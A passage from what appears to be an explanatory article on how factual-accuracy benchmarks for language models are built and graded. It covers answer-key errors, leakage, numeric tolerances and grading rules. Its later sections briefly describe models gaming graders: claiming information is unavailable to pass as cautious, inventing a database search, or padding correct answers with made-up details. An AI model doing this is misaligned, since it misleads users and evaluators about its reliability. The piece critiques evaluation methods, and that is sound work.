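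Across 13 models, average scores on the finished set were nearly the same as on the original. But GPT-4o, one of the three models used as filters, scored 3.5 points lower, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family as another filter, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three drops were statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filter, scored 1.4 points lower, which could be due to chance. Using a model as a filter seems to lower its score on the finished set, and may also lower the scores of related models. However, the new set also has a different mix of topics and answer types, so the drops may have another cause.

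For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they filtered the questions by testing each one on models from many leading developers. Filtering puts the models used for it at a disadvantage, and using more models spreads that disadvantage over more companies. The error rate is still measured on a set with the easier questions removed.

### Leakage

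Once designers publish a test, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A closed-book test is supposed to detect what a model has learned from sources such as music sites. If the model instead learned when *Cry Pretty* went Gold from a copy of SimpleQA, that is *leakage*, or contamination. Epoch AI suspects leakage in the results of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on SimpleQA Verified, whose 1,000 questions are all public.

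Leaked answers make the test questions unrepresentative of the many others that the designer could have asked, even though a model that gives a leaked answer has learned the fact and isn't fabricating it. Suppose a model would normally get 40% of the questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. It scores 55%, but its chance of being right about a fact outside the test is still 40%.

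To limit this, Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their 6,000 questions. They chose the sample so that its topics matched the full set and models got similar results on both. The published questions are enough for a rough overall score but not for a score on a single topic. Each of the 42 topics has only about 14 published questions on average, so one more correct answer would raise a topic's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, gave private questions more weight across its whole set of tests "to prevent gaming". Anyone who tests a model through its developer's own service still has to send the developer the private questions, but can withhold the answers.

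### Ageing and the 2026 revision

Test designers also have to decide how recent the facts should be. Wei and colleagues set SimpleQA's cut-off at the end of 2023 so that the test would be fair to any model whose training data ran at least that far. Jackson and colleagues instead favoured recent facts, and estimated when the answer to each question first became public. They accept that this puts models with older training data at a disadvantage, because they think a test should reward up-to-date knowledge. The effect was small at launch, as fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information from 2025. Questions about recent facts can be useful for studying fabrication, because a model can't remember something published after its training ended, and any exact figure it gives is almost certainly invented or inferred.

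A test becomes less useful as models improve, even if its answers all stay true. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 published questions and those that most models could answer, added new questions, and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that net scores, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, fell by 2 points on average. The median fall was 0.6 points, so a minority of models must have dropped by considerably more. The company attributes the lower scores to the new set of questions and warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

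Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and declines 200. Its accuracy is 50%, its net score is 20, and its hallucination rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%. If the designer removes 200 questions that the model got right, accuracy falls to 37.5% and the net score to zero, but the hallucination rate stays at 60%. The hallucination rate is therefore the steadier measure when a designer removes only questions that every model can answer. The real revision also added questions and removed some that a few models had been getting wrong, so hallucination rates could have changed too.

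Artificial Analysis also published a new public sample and compared it with the private questions. Across 86 models, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the correlation between the two net scores was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. If models had memorised the public questions, their public scores should have been higher. However, Artificial Analysis had adjusted the sample to give results consistent with the private set, so much of the agreement is by design. The questions were also new, which left developers little time to train on them. The comparison will be more informative for later models, because leakage will be the likely explanation if one of them scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

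## Establishing the true answer

Test designers have four main ways to decide which answers to count as true. Several people can look up an answer separately and compare results. A designer can take the answer from one trusted text. A tester can ask about something they know at first hand, such as their own life. Or a tester can ask about something that doesn't exist, so that any specific answer is wrong. All four methods sometimes produce a wrong answer key, which can make a correct answer look like a fabrication.

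### Agreement between researchers

Two people had to agree on each answer in SimpleQA's key. To check how well this had worked, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set. The automatic grader marked 94.4% of the new answers as matching the key, and the researchers examined the other 56 by hand.

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
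| The grader made a mistake | 15 |
| The third person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third person misread their own source | 6 |
| The question or its key was at fault | 28 |

The 28 faults make up 2.8% of the sample, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. With a sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.9% to 4.0%, or about 85 to 175 of the 4,326 questions.

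In many of these cases, the answer in the key is correct but is not the only correct answer. One question was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify driving or flying distance. Another was about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

The audit could detect a fault only if the third person's answer differed from the key. It would miss about half of the questions with two equally good answers, because the third person would happen to choose the one in the key. It would also miss any error that all three people took from the same page, which is a risk because many of the questions draw on Wikipedia. The estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted a human answer that contradicted the key. The true rate of faults is therefore probably somewhat above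 3%.

Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts more directly when they built SimpleQA Verified. They had several models search the web for each answer, and compared the results with the pages that SimpleQA's writers had cited. For names, dates and other non-numerical answers, they corrected the answer key where possible, and dropped the question if it was clearly ambiguous or the sources supported more than one answer. For numbers, they used a model that could run code to check whether every source was within 5% of SimpleQA's answer, and dropped the question if any source was not.

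SimpleQA's key for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, so the 5% rule accepts any source that gives a figure between 7,868 and 8,696. That margin is reasonable for a large count but doesn't suit every number. The key for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees, and a source could be off by 1.7 degrees, or about 180 kilometres, and still count as agreeing. The rule can also miss conflicts between small counts. If one website lists 25 games for a basketball player's season and another lists 26, the two differ by only 4%, so the question stays in the set even though at least one of them must be wrong.

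These checks removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. The two figures measure different things, since an answer key can be right even when some sources disagree with it. But many of the removed questions seem to have been faulty. The change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score implies that it had matched the key on only about a third of them, compared with 54% of the whole set before the cut. This estimate is rough because the corrected answers also affected the score.

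### One trusted text

Jackson and colleagues took the answers for AA-Omniscience from authoritative publications, such as a product's official documentation, and used the latest version where they could. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia. Their program picks a section of a page and has Llama-3.1-70B write a question about it. In a separate step, the same model answers the question from that section alone. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the program tries another question.

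Human annotators checked 250 of these question-and-answer pairs against the Wikipedia text and found 97.2% of the answers correct. *ListQA* (2026), a test of facts that come in lists, reports a similar audit of 481 answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from. It found errors in 8, or 1.7%, mostly because of ambiguous wording. Both audits checked answers only against Wikipedia, so neither could detect mistakes in Wikipedia itself.

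*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. The researchers sampled 700 facts at random and used a program to search the rest of the encyclopaedia for conflicting statements. The program flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The real figure is probably higher, because the program can miss contradictions. The researchers also checked AmbigQA, a set of questions that are each meant to have a single answer in Wikipedia, and found that 4.0% of its answers conflicted with another passage.

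The 4.0% of AmbigQA's keys that conflict with a Wikipedia passage aren't necessarily wrong, since the passage may be the mistaken one. The method also misses any error that Wikipedia repeats consistently, because such an error produces no contradiction.

An answer key can also go out of date. Bang and colleagues cite a question from TruthfulQA, an older set of questions about popular misconceptions, that asks where in Asia cannabis is legal. The answer in the key is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. After the set came out, Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time, which made the key wrong. The question also doesn't specify recreational use, so a model could reasonably name a country that allows only medical use.

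### The tester's own knowledge

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested models on facts about his own life, which he could check without outside sources. Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every statement in the replies. He knows of nobody else with his name, so the models could not have confused him with a namesake. Kalai had earlier taken a similar approach when he asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday.

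Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no errors. The others made between one and at least ten, including these:

| Detail | True answer | Some of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 (two models) |
| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007 (three models), 2009 (two models) |
| University of doctorate | Rennes 1 | Lille, Bordeaux |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill, Gothenburg |

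All five wrong doctorate years are off by exactly one. Years invented at random would be more spread out, so these models had probably retained or inferred roughly when he finished. Knowing the true answer for certain makes the grading more reliable, but it doesn't show what information a model had.

The error counts are also hard to compare because the models wrote different amounts, and a model that gives fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times the length of the shortest, from GPT-5 nano. gpt-oss-20b made the most errors, and GPT-5 nano made none. A set of fixed questions would avoid this problem.

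First-hand knowledge doesn't prevent mistakes in recording the results. Monperrus writes that he tested 29 models but lists 33, and he reports eight errors for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the table. The paper also prints the correct answers, so future models may learn them from it.

The method is hard to scale because someone with first-hand knowledge has to read every reply. Monperrus tried using other models as judges, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of the errors he had found, with few false alarms. But the judges worked from his list of known false statements, so they couldn't detect fabrications that weren't on it.

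### Questions with no true answer

Bang and colleagues used two methods to create names of nonexistent things to ask models about. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, a program swapped words between real names and checked that the result was not in a large database of species or medicines, which produced 8,000 names. For businesses, events and products, language models made up the names. Because models often recognised names they had invented themselves, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. They then searched the web and kept only names that didn't appear in the results, which left another 1,950.

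The table gives the share of invented things that each model treated as real.

| Model | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Medicines | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 82% | 91% | 22% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | 94% | 11% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 78% | 76% | 90% | 0% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 78% |

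Most of these models accepted invented bacteria far more often than invented businesses, probably because a swapped Latin name looks just like a real one. Models were most likely to accept an invented business or event if it was in a place that books mention moderately often. Bang and colleagues suggest that models can detect that they have little information about obscure places, and have enough information about famous ones to detect that the invented business or event is missing from it.

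Gemma refused every medicine question the researchers looked at, so they set its figure for medicines to zero. That zero doesn't show that Gemma can recognise invented drugs. A model that refused every question of any kind would get a perfect score on this test, so testers need to combine the test with questions that do have answers.

Proving that something doesn't exist is also hard. No database lists every species, and a small café may not appear online. If an invented name happens to be real, the test will count a correct description of it as a fabrication. Such coincidences are probably rare among thousands of odd name combinations. A bigger concern is that the prompts imply that the thing exists, so a model may just be accepting the user's premise.

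### Why numbers cause trouble

Semnani and colleagues studied 331 contradictions in Wikipedia and found that 54.7% were numerical. In 42% of those, the two numbers differed by one, and many of these were dates or years.

An agency may release an early count and correct it a year later, and both figures stay on the web. SimpleQA's answer key gives the number of UN Volunteers as 8,282, but a model tested by Haas and colleagues answered 8,333. A revision or a different way of counting could produce such a gap.

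The answer key and a reasonable answer can also define the same quantity differently. P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. SimpleQA's key gives the length of his tenure as 1 year and 161 days, while one model answered 1 year and 162 days. After the first full year, the remaining period from 12 July to 20 December 1986 is 161 days if the last day doesn't count and 162 if it does. The model had the right dates and counted in a reasonable way, but the original grader marked it wrong.

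Many figures are true only at a particular time. If a question about a city's population doesn't specify a year, it has a different answer for every census. Even specifying the year may not be enough if the figure changed during that year.

Websites also copy numbers from one another, which weakens any rule that requires two sources. Suppose each website gets 2% of figures wrong. Two websites that researched a figure separately would both be wrong only 0.04% of the time, and would rarely give the same wrong number. But if the second website copied from the first half the time, the two would agree on a wrong number for about 1% of figures. Test designers also copy errors from earlier tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses statistical methods to find faulty test questions, traced mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro,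 a multiple-choice exam, into later tests built from them.

Semnani and colleagues describe a disputed date that shows how such an error can get past several checks. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the French duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table of the dukes, however, dates the creation of the title to 1492, so an editor may have entered his birth year in the wrong place.

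Suppose a test asks what year the title was created. If one researcher uses the table and another uses a page with the correct date, their answers will differ and the designer will drop the question. If both use the table, or a website that copied it, they will agree on 1492. A program that writes questions from the table will also produce 1492, and an auditor who compares the key with the table will approve it. A 5% rule wouldn't help either, because 1492 is only 1.5% away from the correct year, 1515. Haas and colleagues sensibly did not apply their 5% rule to dates.

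The test would then mark a model wrong for answering 1515 and reward one that had learned the table's mistake. A careful auditor might notice that the table lists François as receiving a duchy in the year he was born. To settle the matter, the auditor would need a source that doesn't depend on either Wikipedia page, ideally a record of the original grant.

### How difficult questions collect wrong keys

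Designers often keep the questions that models fail, and models usually fail when the key is wrong. Suppose a designer drafts 10,000 questions, and 300 of them, or 3%, have wrong keys. The models fail all 300 of those and 40% of the other 9,700, which is 3,880. If the designer keeps only the failures, the finished set has 4,180 questions, and

300 ÷ (300 + 3,880) = 7.2%

of its keys are wrong. The designer has more than doubled the error rate without adding a single mistake. The problem gets worse with stronger models. If they fail only 10% of the sound questions, the designer keeps 970 of those along with the same 300 faulty ones, and 23.6% of the keys are wrong.

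In practice the effect is somewhat weaker, because models sometimes match a wrong key. They may have learned the same mistake, or they may happen to give the key's answer to an ambiguous question. If the models matched 60 of the 300 wrong keys, the designer would keep only 240 of them, and the error rate in the first example would be 5.8%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, used this kind of filter: its makers accepted only questions that leading models failed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's makers later did their own check and put the error rate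 at 18%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. When they tested eight models on both versions, average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. The gain was 30 to 40 points on questions with errors in the wording or answer key, where the original exam had marked many good answers wrong.

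Selection is probably not the only cause of these error rates. Questions that are hard for models are often hard for people to write and check, and many in this exam require long reasoning. An exact date is easier to verify, so the rates don't apply directly to tests such as SimpleQA.

The order of the steps also matters. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that models had failed, which would have favoured questions with wrong answer keys. They reconciled the sources only after this selection, which may help explain why they had to discard so many questions. Their last cut for difficulty came after the clean-up and removed only 73 of 1,073 questions, so it could have raised the share of any remaining wrong keys by at most about 7%, for example from 1% to 1.07%.

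Designers can also find errors in the answer key by rechecking questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a similar approach to the claims in long research reports. Experts working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The study treats a model's disagreement with the key as a reason to check both the key and the model's answer.

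Rechecking only the questions that models fail is an efficient way to find errors in the answer key, but it will almost always raise the models' scores, and it never finds wrong keys that match the models' answers. Also checking a random sample of the answers marked correct would help to fix this.

### Why key errors matter more for better models

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model answers every question and is equally likely to know the true answer whether the key is right or wrong. It never matches a wrong key, so all 30 of those answers are marked wrong. The table shows how many of the model's apparent fabrications are correct answers.

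| How often the model is really right | Answers marked wrong | Correct answers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 612 | 12 | 2% |
| 70% | 321 | 21 | 7% |
| 90% | 127 | 27 | 21% |
| 97% | 59 | 29 | 49% |
| 99% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

If 3% of the entries in the answer key are wrong, those errors barely matter when testing a weak model, but they account for about half of the apparent fabrications by a model that is right 97% of the time.

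The share of apparent fabrications that are actually correct also grows if a model abstains when it is unsure. If a model is right 40% of the time, wrong 5% of the time and declines the rest, the grader marks about 62 of its answers wrong, and 12 of those, or 19%, are correct. The model in the first row of the table is also right 40% of the time, but it guesses at everything else, so the same 12 correct answers make up only 2% of its apparent fabrications. Errors in the key therefore distort the results more for models that abstain.

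A model that gives only true answers can score at most 97% on this test. A higher score would mean the model had matched some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it had learned the same errors or seen the test's answers.

Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. This suggests that few of its reference answers are badly wrong, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers had used models with web search to decide which questions to keep.

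## Deciding whether an answer is right

Even with a correct answer key, a grader has to decide whether a reply matches it. The reply "sasha and malia obama" clearly matches "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama", but it is less obvious whether 180 stars per hour matches 200. Numbers cause much of the difficulty because an answer can be off by 0.002% or by a factor of ten, and a test has to set an error limit somewhere in between.

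### How close a number has to be

SimpleQA's grader is a version of ChatGPT that receives the question, the key, the reply and a page of instructions. Wei and colleagues told it to accept a number only if it is correct to the last significant figure in the key. In their example, the key for a paper's citation count is 120k, which has two significant figures. Answers of 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect.

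This rule makes the tolerance depend on how the question writer wrote the number. A key of 120k allows an error of about 4%, but if the writer had copied a full count such as 120,314 from a web page, only that exact number would pass. A key of 200 is ambiguous. The grader should accept anything from 150 to 250 if only the 2 is significant, but only 200 if all three digits are. The instructions are also inconsistent with the rule. An example meant to show that a reply can leave out the unit counts 1.75 as correct for a height of 1.73 m.

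For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues dropped the rule and added acceptable ranges to the numerical answer keys. They sorted 201 numerical answers into four categories.

| Kind of answer | Margin | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 | 42% |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 | 6% |
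| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | Not applicable | 16 | 8% |

The correct answer in the key for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, but any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct, including one model's answer of 8,333.

The percentages are only a guide. The scheme lists coordinates under 1%, but a percentage makes little sense for a longitude, because its size depends on how far the place is from Greenwich. One percent is about 36 kilometres for Lilongwe and only about 90 metres for central London. Haas and colleagues gave Lilongwe a much tighter range, from about 1.6 kilometres west of the key to 3 kilometres east. They allowed more room for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour. The key is 105 km and the range is 103 to 107 km, nearly 2% on each side, so one model's answer of 103 km was just within it.

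The new ranges are sometimes stricter than the old rule. For an answer key of 120k citations, the accepted range is now only 118k to 122k, and for the height of 1.73 m it is 1.72 to 1.74 m. The old rule was lenient when a writer had rounded the number and very strict when a writer had copied it in full. Overall, the change raised scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.9 points, which is about 20 questions, or a tenth of the numerical ones.

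AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke (a measure of the energy it releases when burned) in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 million Btu per short ton | Incorrect |
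| Not certain without checking a reliable source | Not attempted |

The extra grade is useful for measuring fabrication. A model that answers 25 may well have learned a rounded figure, and marking that answer wrong would group it with an answer of 28.0. In the net score, a partially correct answer counts neither for nor against the model.

However, the grader's instructions apply the distinction unevenly. They count a reply of 100.2 million as correct when the key for a company's earnings is 100 million, but count 28.1 million as only partially correct when the key for its profit is 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question requires. Both replies round to the key. In a third example, the question asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a feature, and the key is 1.5.0. The instructions count a reply of 1.5 as incorrect, although they also describe it as "correct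 but incomplete". Version numbers do need an exact match, since 1.5.0 and 1.5.1 are different releases, but an incomplete version number seems to fit the definition of a partially correct answer better than that of an incorrect one.

Other tests leave more to the grader's judgement. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows the grader for Humanity's Last Exam to accept a numerical answer "within a small margin of error", but doesn't specify the margin. In the company's own data analysis test, the answer must match any precision the question specifies; otherwise, the grader accepts any sensible rounding of the answer key. So the same slightly rounded number could pass on one test, get partial credit on another and fail on a third.

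### The exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle

One SimpleQA question asks for the exact number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The original answer key is 2,111,578. A model tested by Haas and colleagues gave 2,111,532 as the exact number, citing official figures from the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions. Under the original instructions, the grader marked this incorrect. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so the same answer now counts as correct.

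There is a good case for the change. The answer is off by 46 visitors, or 0.002%, which would matter to almost nobody. The first five digits are right, and a blind guess between 1 and 4 million would match them only about once in 30,000 tries, so the model had almost certainly learned this figure or one very close to it. Marking the answer wrong would group it with a made-up answer like 3.4 million, and anyone who measures fabrication by counting wrong answers would count both as fabricated.

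On the other hand, the question required an exact number, and the model presented its number as exact and named a source. If the key matches the association's figure, the association never published the number that the model attributed to it. The answer is then partly fabricated, because the model had learned enough to support "about 2.11 million" but not the final 32. Someone who copied the sentence into an article would misquote an official statistic.

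Allowing a range is easier to defend than making it this wide. An answer of 2,014,306 would also pass, even if the model had learned only that the castle gets about two million visitors a year. A much narrower range would have accepted 2,111,532 and rejected most guesses. If the designers were happy with an answer within 5%, they could have removed the word "exact" from the question, since an answer's stated precision is separate from its accuracy.

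### How often a guess falls within the range

Tolerance gives a model some chance of being marked correct when it has no idea of the answer. Take a model that knows only that a famous castle gets between 1 and 4 million visitors a year, and that picks a number evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, equal ratios take up equal space, so the guess is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 million as between 2 and 4 million. The chance of landing within 5% of the true number is the width of the accepted range divided by the width of the whole range, with both measured in logarithms:

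ln(1.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 1) = 0.100 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 7.2%

For a 1% tolerance, the top of the fraction becomes ln(1.01 ÷ 0.99), or 0.020, and the chance is about 1.4%. This chance doesn't depend on the true number, as long as the whole accepted range lies between 1 million and 4 million. The logarithmic scale makes little difference here. If the model picked evenly on an ordinary scale, the chance of landing within 5% of the castle's figure would be 7.0%.

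The same calculation shows how much the form of the key matters under the last-significant-figure rule.

| Key and rule | Accepted answers | Chance for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| "2 million", last significant figure | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 37% |
| 2,111,578, within 5% | 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 | 7.2% |
| "2.1 million", last significant figure | 2.05 to 2.15 million | 3.4% |
| 2,111,578, within 1% | 2,090,462 to 2,132,694 | 1.4% |
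| 2,111,578, within 0.1% | 2,109,466 to 2,113,690 | 0.14% |
| 2,111,578, last significant figure | That number only | About 1 in 3 million |

A tolerance of 0.1% would suit this question well. It accepts 2,111,532, and the guess would succeed only about once in 700 tries.

A model can often narrow the range without knowing the fact. If it has learned roughly how busy large British castles are, it might guess between 1.7 and 2.55 million. The top of that range is only 1.5 times the bottom, so the chance of landing within 5% of the true figure rises to 25%, and the chance of landing within 1% rises to 5%. A 5% tolerance would therefore accept a quarter of such answers, even though the model doesn't know the 2018 figure and is fabricating most of the digits if it gives seven as fact.

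In SimpleQA Verified, lucky guesses add few correct answers in total because only 12 questions have a 5% range. If a model knew none of the 96 answers with a percentage margin and guessed each within a factor of four, it would get about 2 right by luck (84 × 1.4% + 12 × 7.2%). With the narrower guesses, it would get about 7. Gemini gained about 20 questions when Haas and colleagues added the ranges, so luck probably explains less than half of its gain. Most of the rest were presumably near misses like the UN Volunteers answer, which suggests that a fair number of half-remembered figures were marked wrong under the old rule.

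Requiring an exact match doesn't prevent lucky guesses when the numbers are small. For example, one question is how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season, and the expected answer is 25. A model might use the typical length of a college season to narrow the answer to about 20 plausible numbers, which gives it a 5% chance of guessing correctly. At that rate, a model that guessed on all 89 exact-match questions would get four or five right, more than the two expected from guessing over a wide range on questions that allow a margin of error. Large, precise numbers with a narrow tolerance are therefore better for detecting fabrication.

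### Hedges, lists and denials

Many replies are not plain answers. A model may express doubt, list several possibilities or deny that anyone knows. Haas and colleagues rewrote several of SimpleQA's rules for grading such replies, so the same words can get different grades on SimpleQA and on their test. Most of the examples in the grading instructions use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

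| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The right names, with doubt | Correct | Correct |
| A wrong name, with doubt | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right, with no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Several possibilities, then a choice of the right one | Unclear | Correct |
| Obama has no children | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I cannot find any information" about how many children he has | No example | Not attempted |
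| "Around 100k" citations, when the key is 120k | Not attempted | Not attempted |

On both tests, the grader mostly ignores doubt when a reply gives a single answer, which makes it hard to reward a model for expressing doubt.

The clearest change is in how the grader treats lists of possible answers. Under the original instructions, a wrong name in the list contradicts the key, and OpenAI likewise gives "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as an incorrect answer to a question about who scored in a football match. Haas and colleagues have the grader judge only the model's final choice, and count the reply as not attempted if the model never makes one. They wanted to prevent a model from gaining by listing guesses in the hope that one is right.

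The new rule fits the meaning of fabrication better, because a model that offers three pairs of names and says it doesn't know which is right has not stated any of them as fact. But under this rule, a model that writes "perhaps 24 October or 25 October, I'm not sure" counts as abstaining, while one that writes "perhaps 24 October, I'm not sure" counts as wrong if the true date is the 23rd, even though it also labelled its guess and made only one.

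AA-Omniscience goes further in treating doubt as abstention. Its grading instructions include the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, with Carl Ginet as the correct answer. One sample reply is that the model is not aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues have the grader mark this as not attempted because the reply includes an admission of not knowing. The model is neither credited for naming Ginet nor penalized for naming Goldman.

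Approximate answers can also avoid being marked incorrect. On both versions of SimpleQA, a reply of "100k" is incorrect when the key is 120k, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the key. That is reasonable for "more than 50k", which is true but doesn't answer the question, but with "around 100k", the word "around" alone changes the grade from incorrect to not attempted. It is unclear from the examples how far off an approximation can be before it counts as incorrect. If a model answered "around 5 million" for Edinburgh Castle, most people would call it wrong, but a grader that follows the example literally might mark it as not attempted.

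Fabrication is hardest to measure when a model says it cannot find the subject of a question. One question asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. A model replied that it could not find such a player in the major football databases it had access to. The revised instructions treat replies like this as not attempted, which is fair as a judgment about the name. But if the model had no search tool, as the test requires, it made up the database search.

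Another question is how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, worked in his department. The answer key gives 7. A model replied that the exact number isn't stated in the show, only that he had been there a very long time. If the key is right, this reply is false, and a user who believed it would stop looking for the answer. Yet it closely resembles replies that count as abstentions under the new instructions. "Nobody has published the number" can pass as caution because it denies only that the fact is available, whereas "Obama has no children" is an error because it denies the fact itself. A model that learned to say information was unavailable whenever it was unsure would look more reliable than it was.

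Under the revised instructions, the grader also ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the key. The answer of 103 km for the Cape Town Cycle Tour came with an explanation that the organisers had shortened the race because of extreme heat, which the grader does not assess. This keeps the grading simple, but a correct grade covers only the date, count or name, so a model can surround a correct number with invented details without affecting its grade.

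### Testing the grader

Haas and colleagues found many of these problems by looking for replies on which the original grader disagreed with itself. They collected answers from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times. To expose its doubts, they set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to the high value of 2.0. They then read the replies whose grades varied most and found four recurring patterns:

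- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- approximately correct numbers
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- soft refusals, hedges and objections to the question.

One question was who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had served until 27 May 1950. The grader seems to have been unsure whether the different year counted as a contradiction.

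The approximate number was in an answer about the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon. The answer key gives her rate by 1913 as 200 stars per hour, and the model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The last-significant-figure rule probably contributed to the disagreement, because 180 is correct if the 200 in the key has one significant figure and incorrect if it has two or three. Three per minute is also a natural way to round the same rate, so the model may well have learned the fact, but a 1% margin would still make 180 wrong.

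Repeated grading detects only inconsistency, so it would miss a mistake that a grader makes ten times out of ten. Because the experiment used a high temperature, the amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to how often grades would change in normal use. Haas and colleagues used the experiment to find weak points in the instructions and, based on what they found, expanded the instructions from 963 words to 1,124.

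Comparing the grader's marks with human judgments gives a better idea of its error rate. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies that SimpleQA's grader had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted, and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. With a sample this size, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In their check of human answers, the grader wrongly failed 15 of roughly 960 correct answers, or 1.6%.

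Like errors in the answer key, grader errors matter more for better models. If a grader marks 1.6% of correct answers wrong, these misgraded answers make up only 1% of all answers marked wrong for a model that is right 40% of the time, but 23% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared grades from four models with human grades. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a version that reasons before it answers, because it agreed with the human grades more closely than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or a large Qwen model. This is a sensible way to choose a grader, but they do not report how often each model agreed with people, so readers cannot tell how reliable the chosen one is.

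Artificial Analysis switched its grader to a newer Gemini model in the first half of 2026, after Google retired the old one, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The company says it checked Luna against human judgement on two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of long documents. Neither has AA-Omniscience's partial grade or its special treatment of abstentions, so the check is only indirect evidence of how well Luna applies them. Changing the grader can also change a model's score when the model and the questions stay the same. To rule this out, a tester has to keep the old replies and have the new grader mark them again.

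### Units, notation and strict parsing

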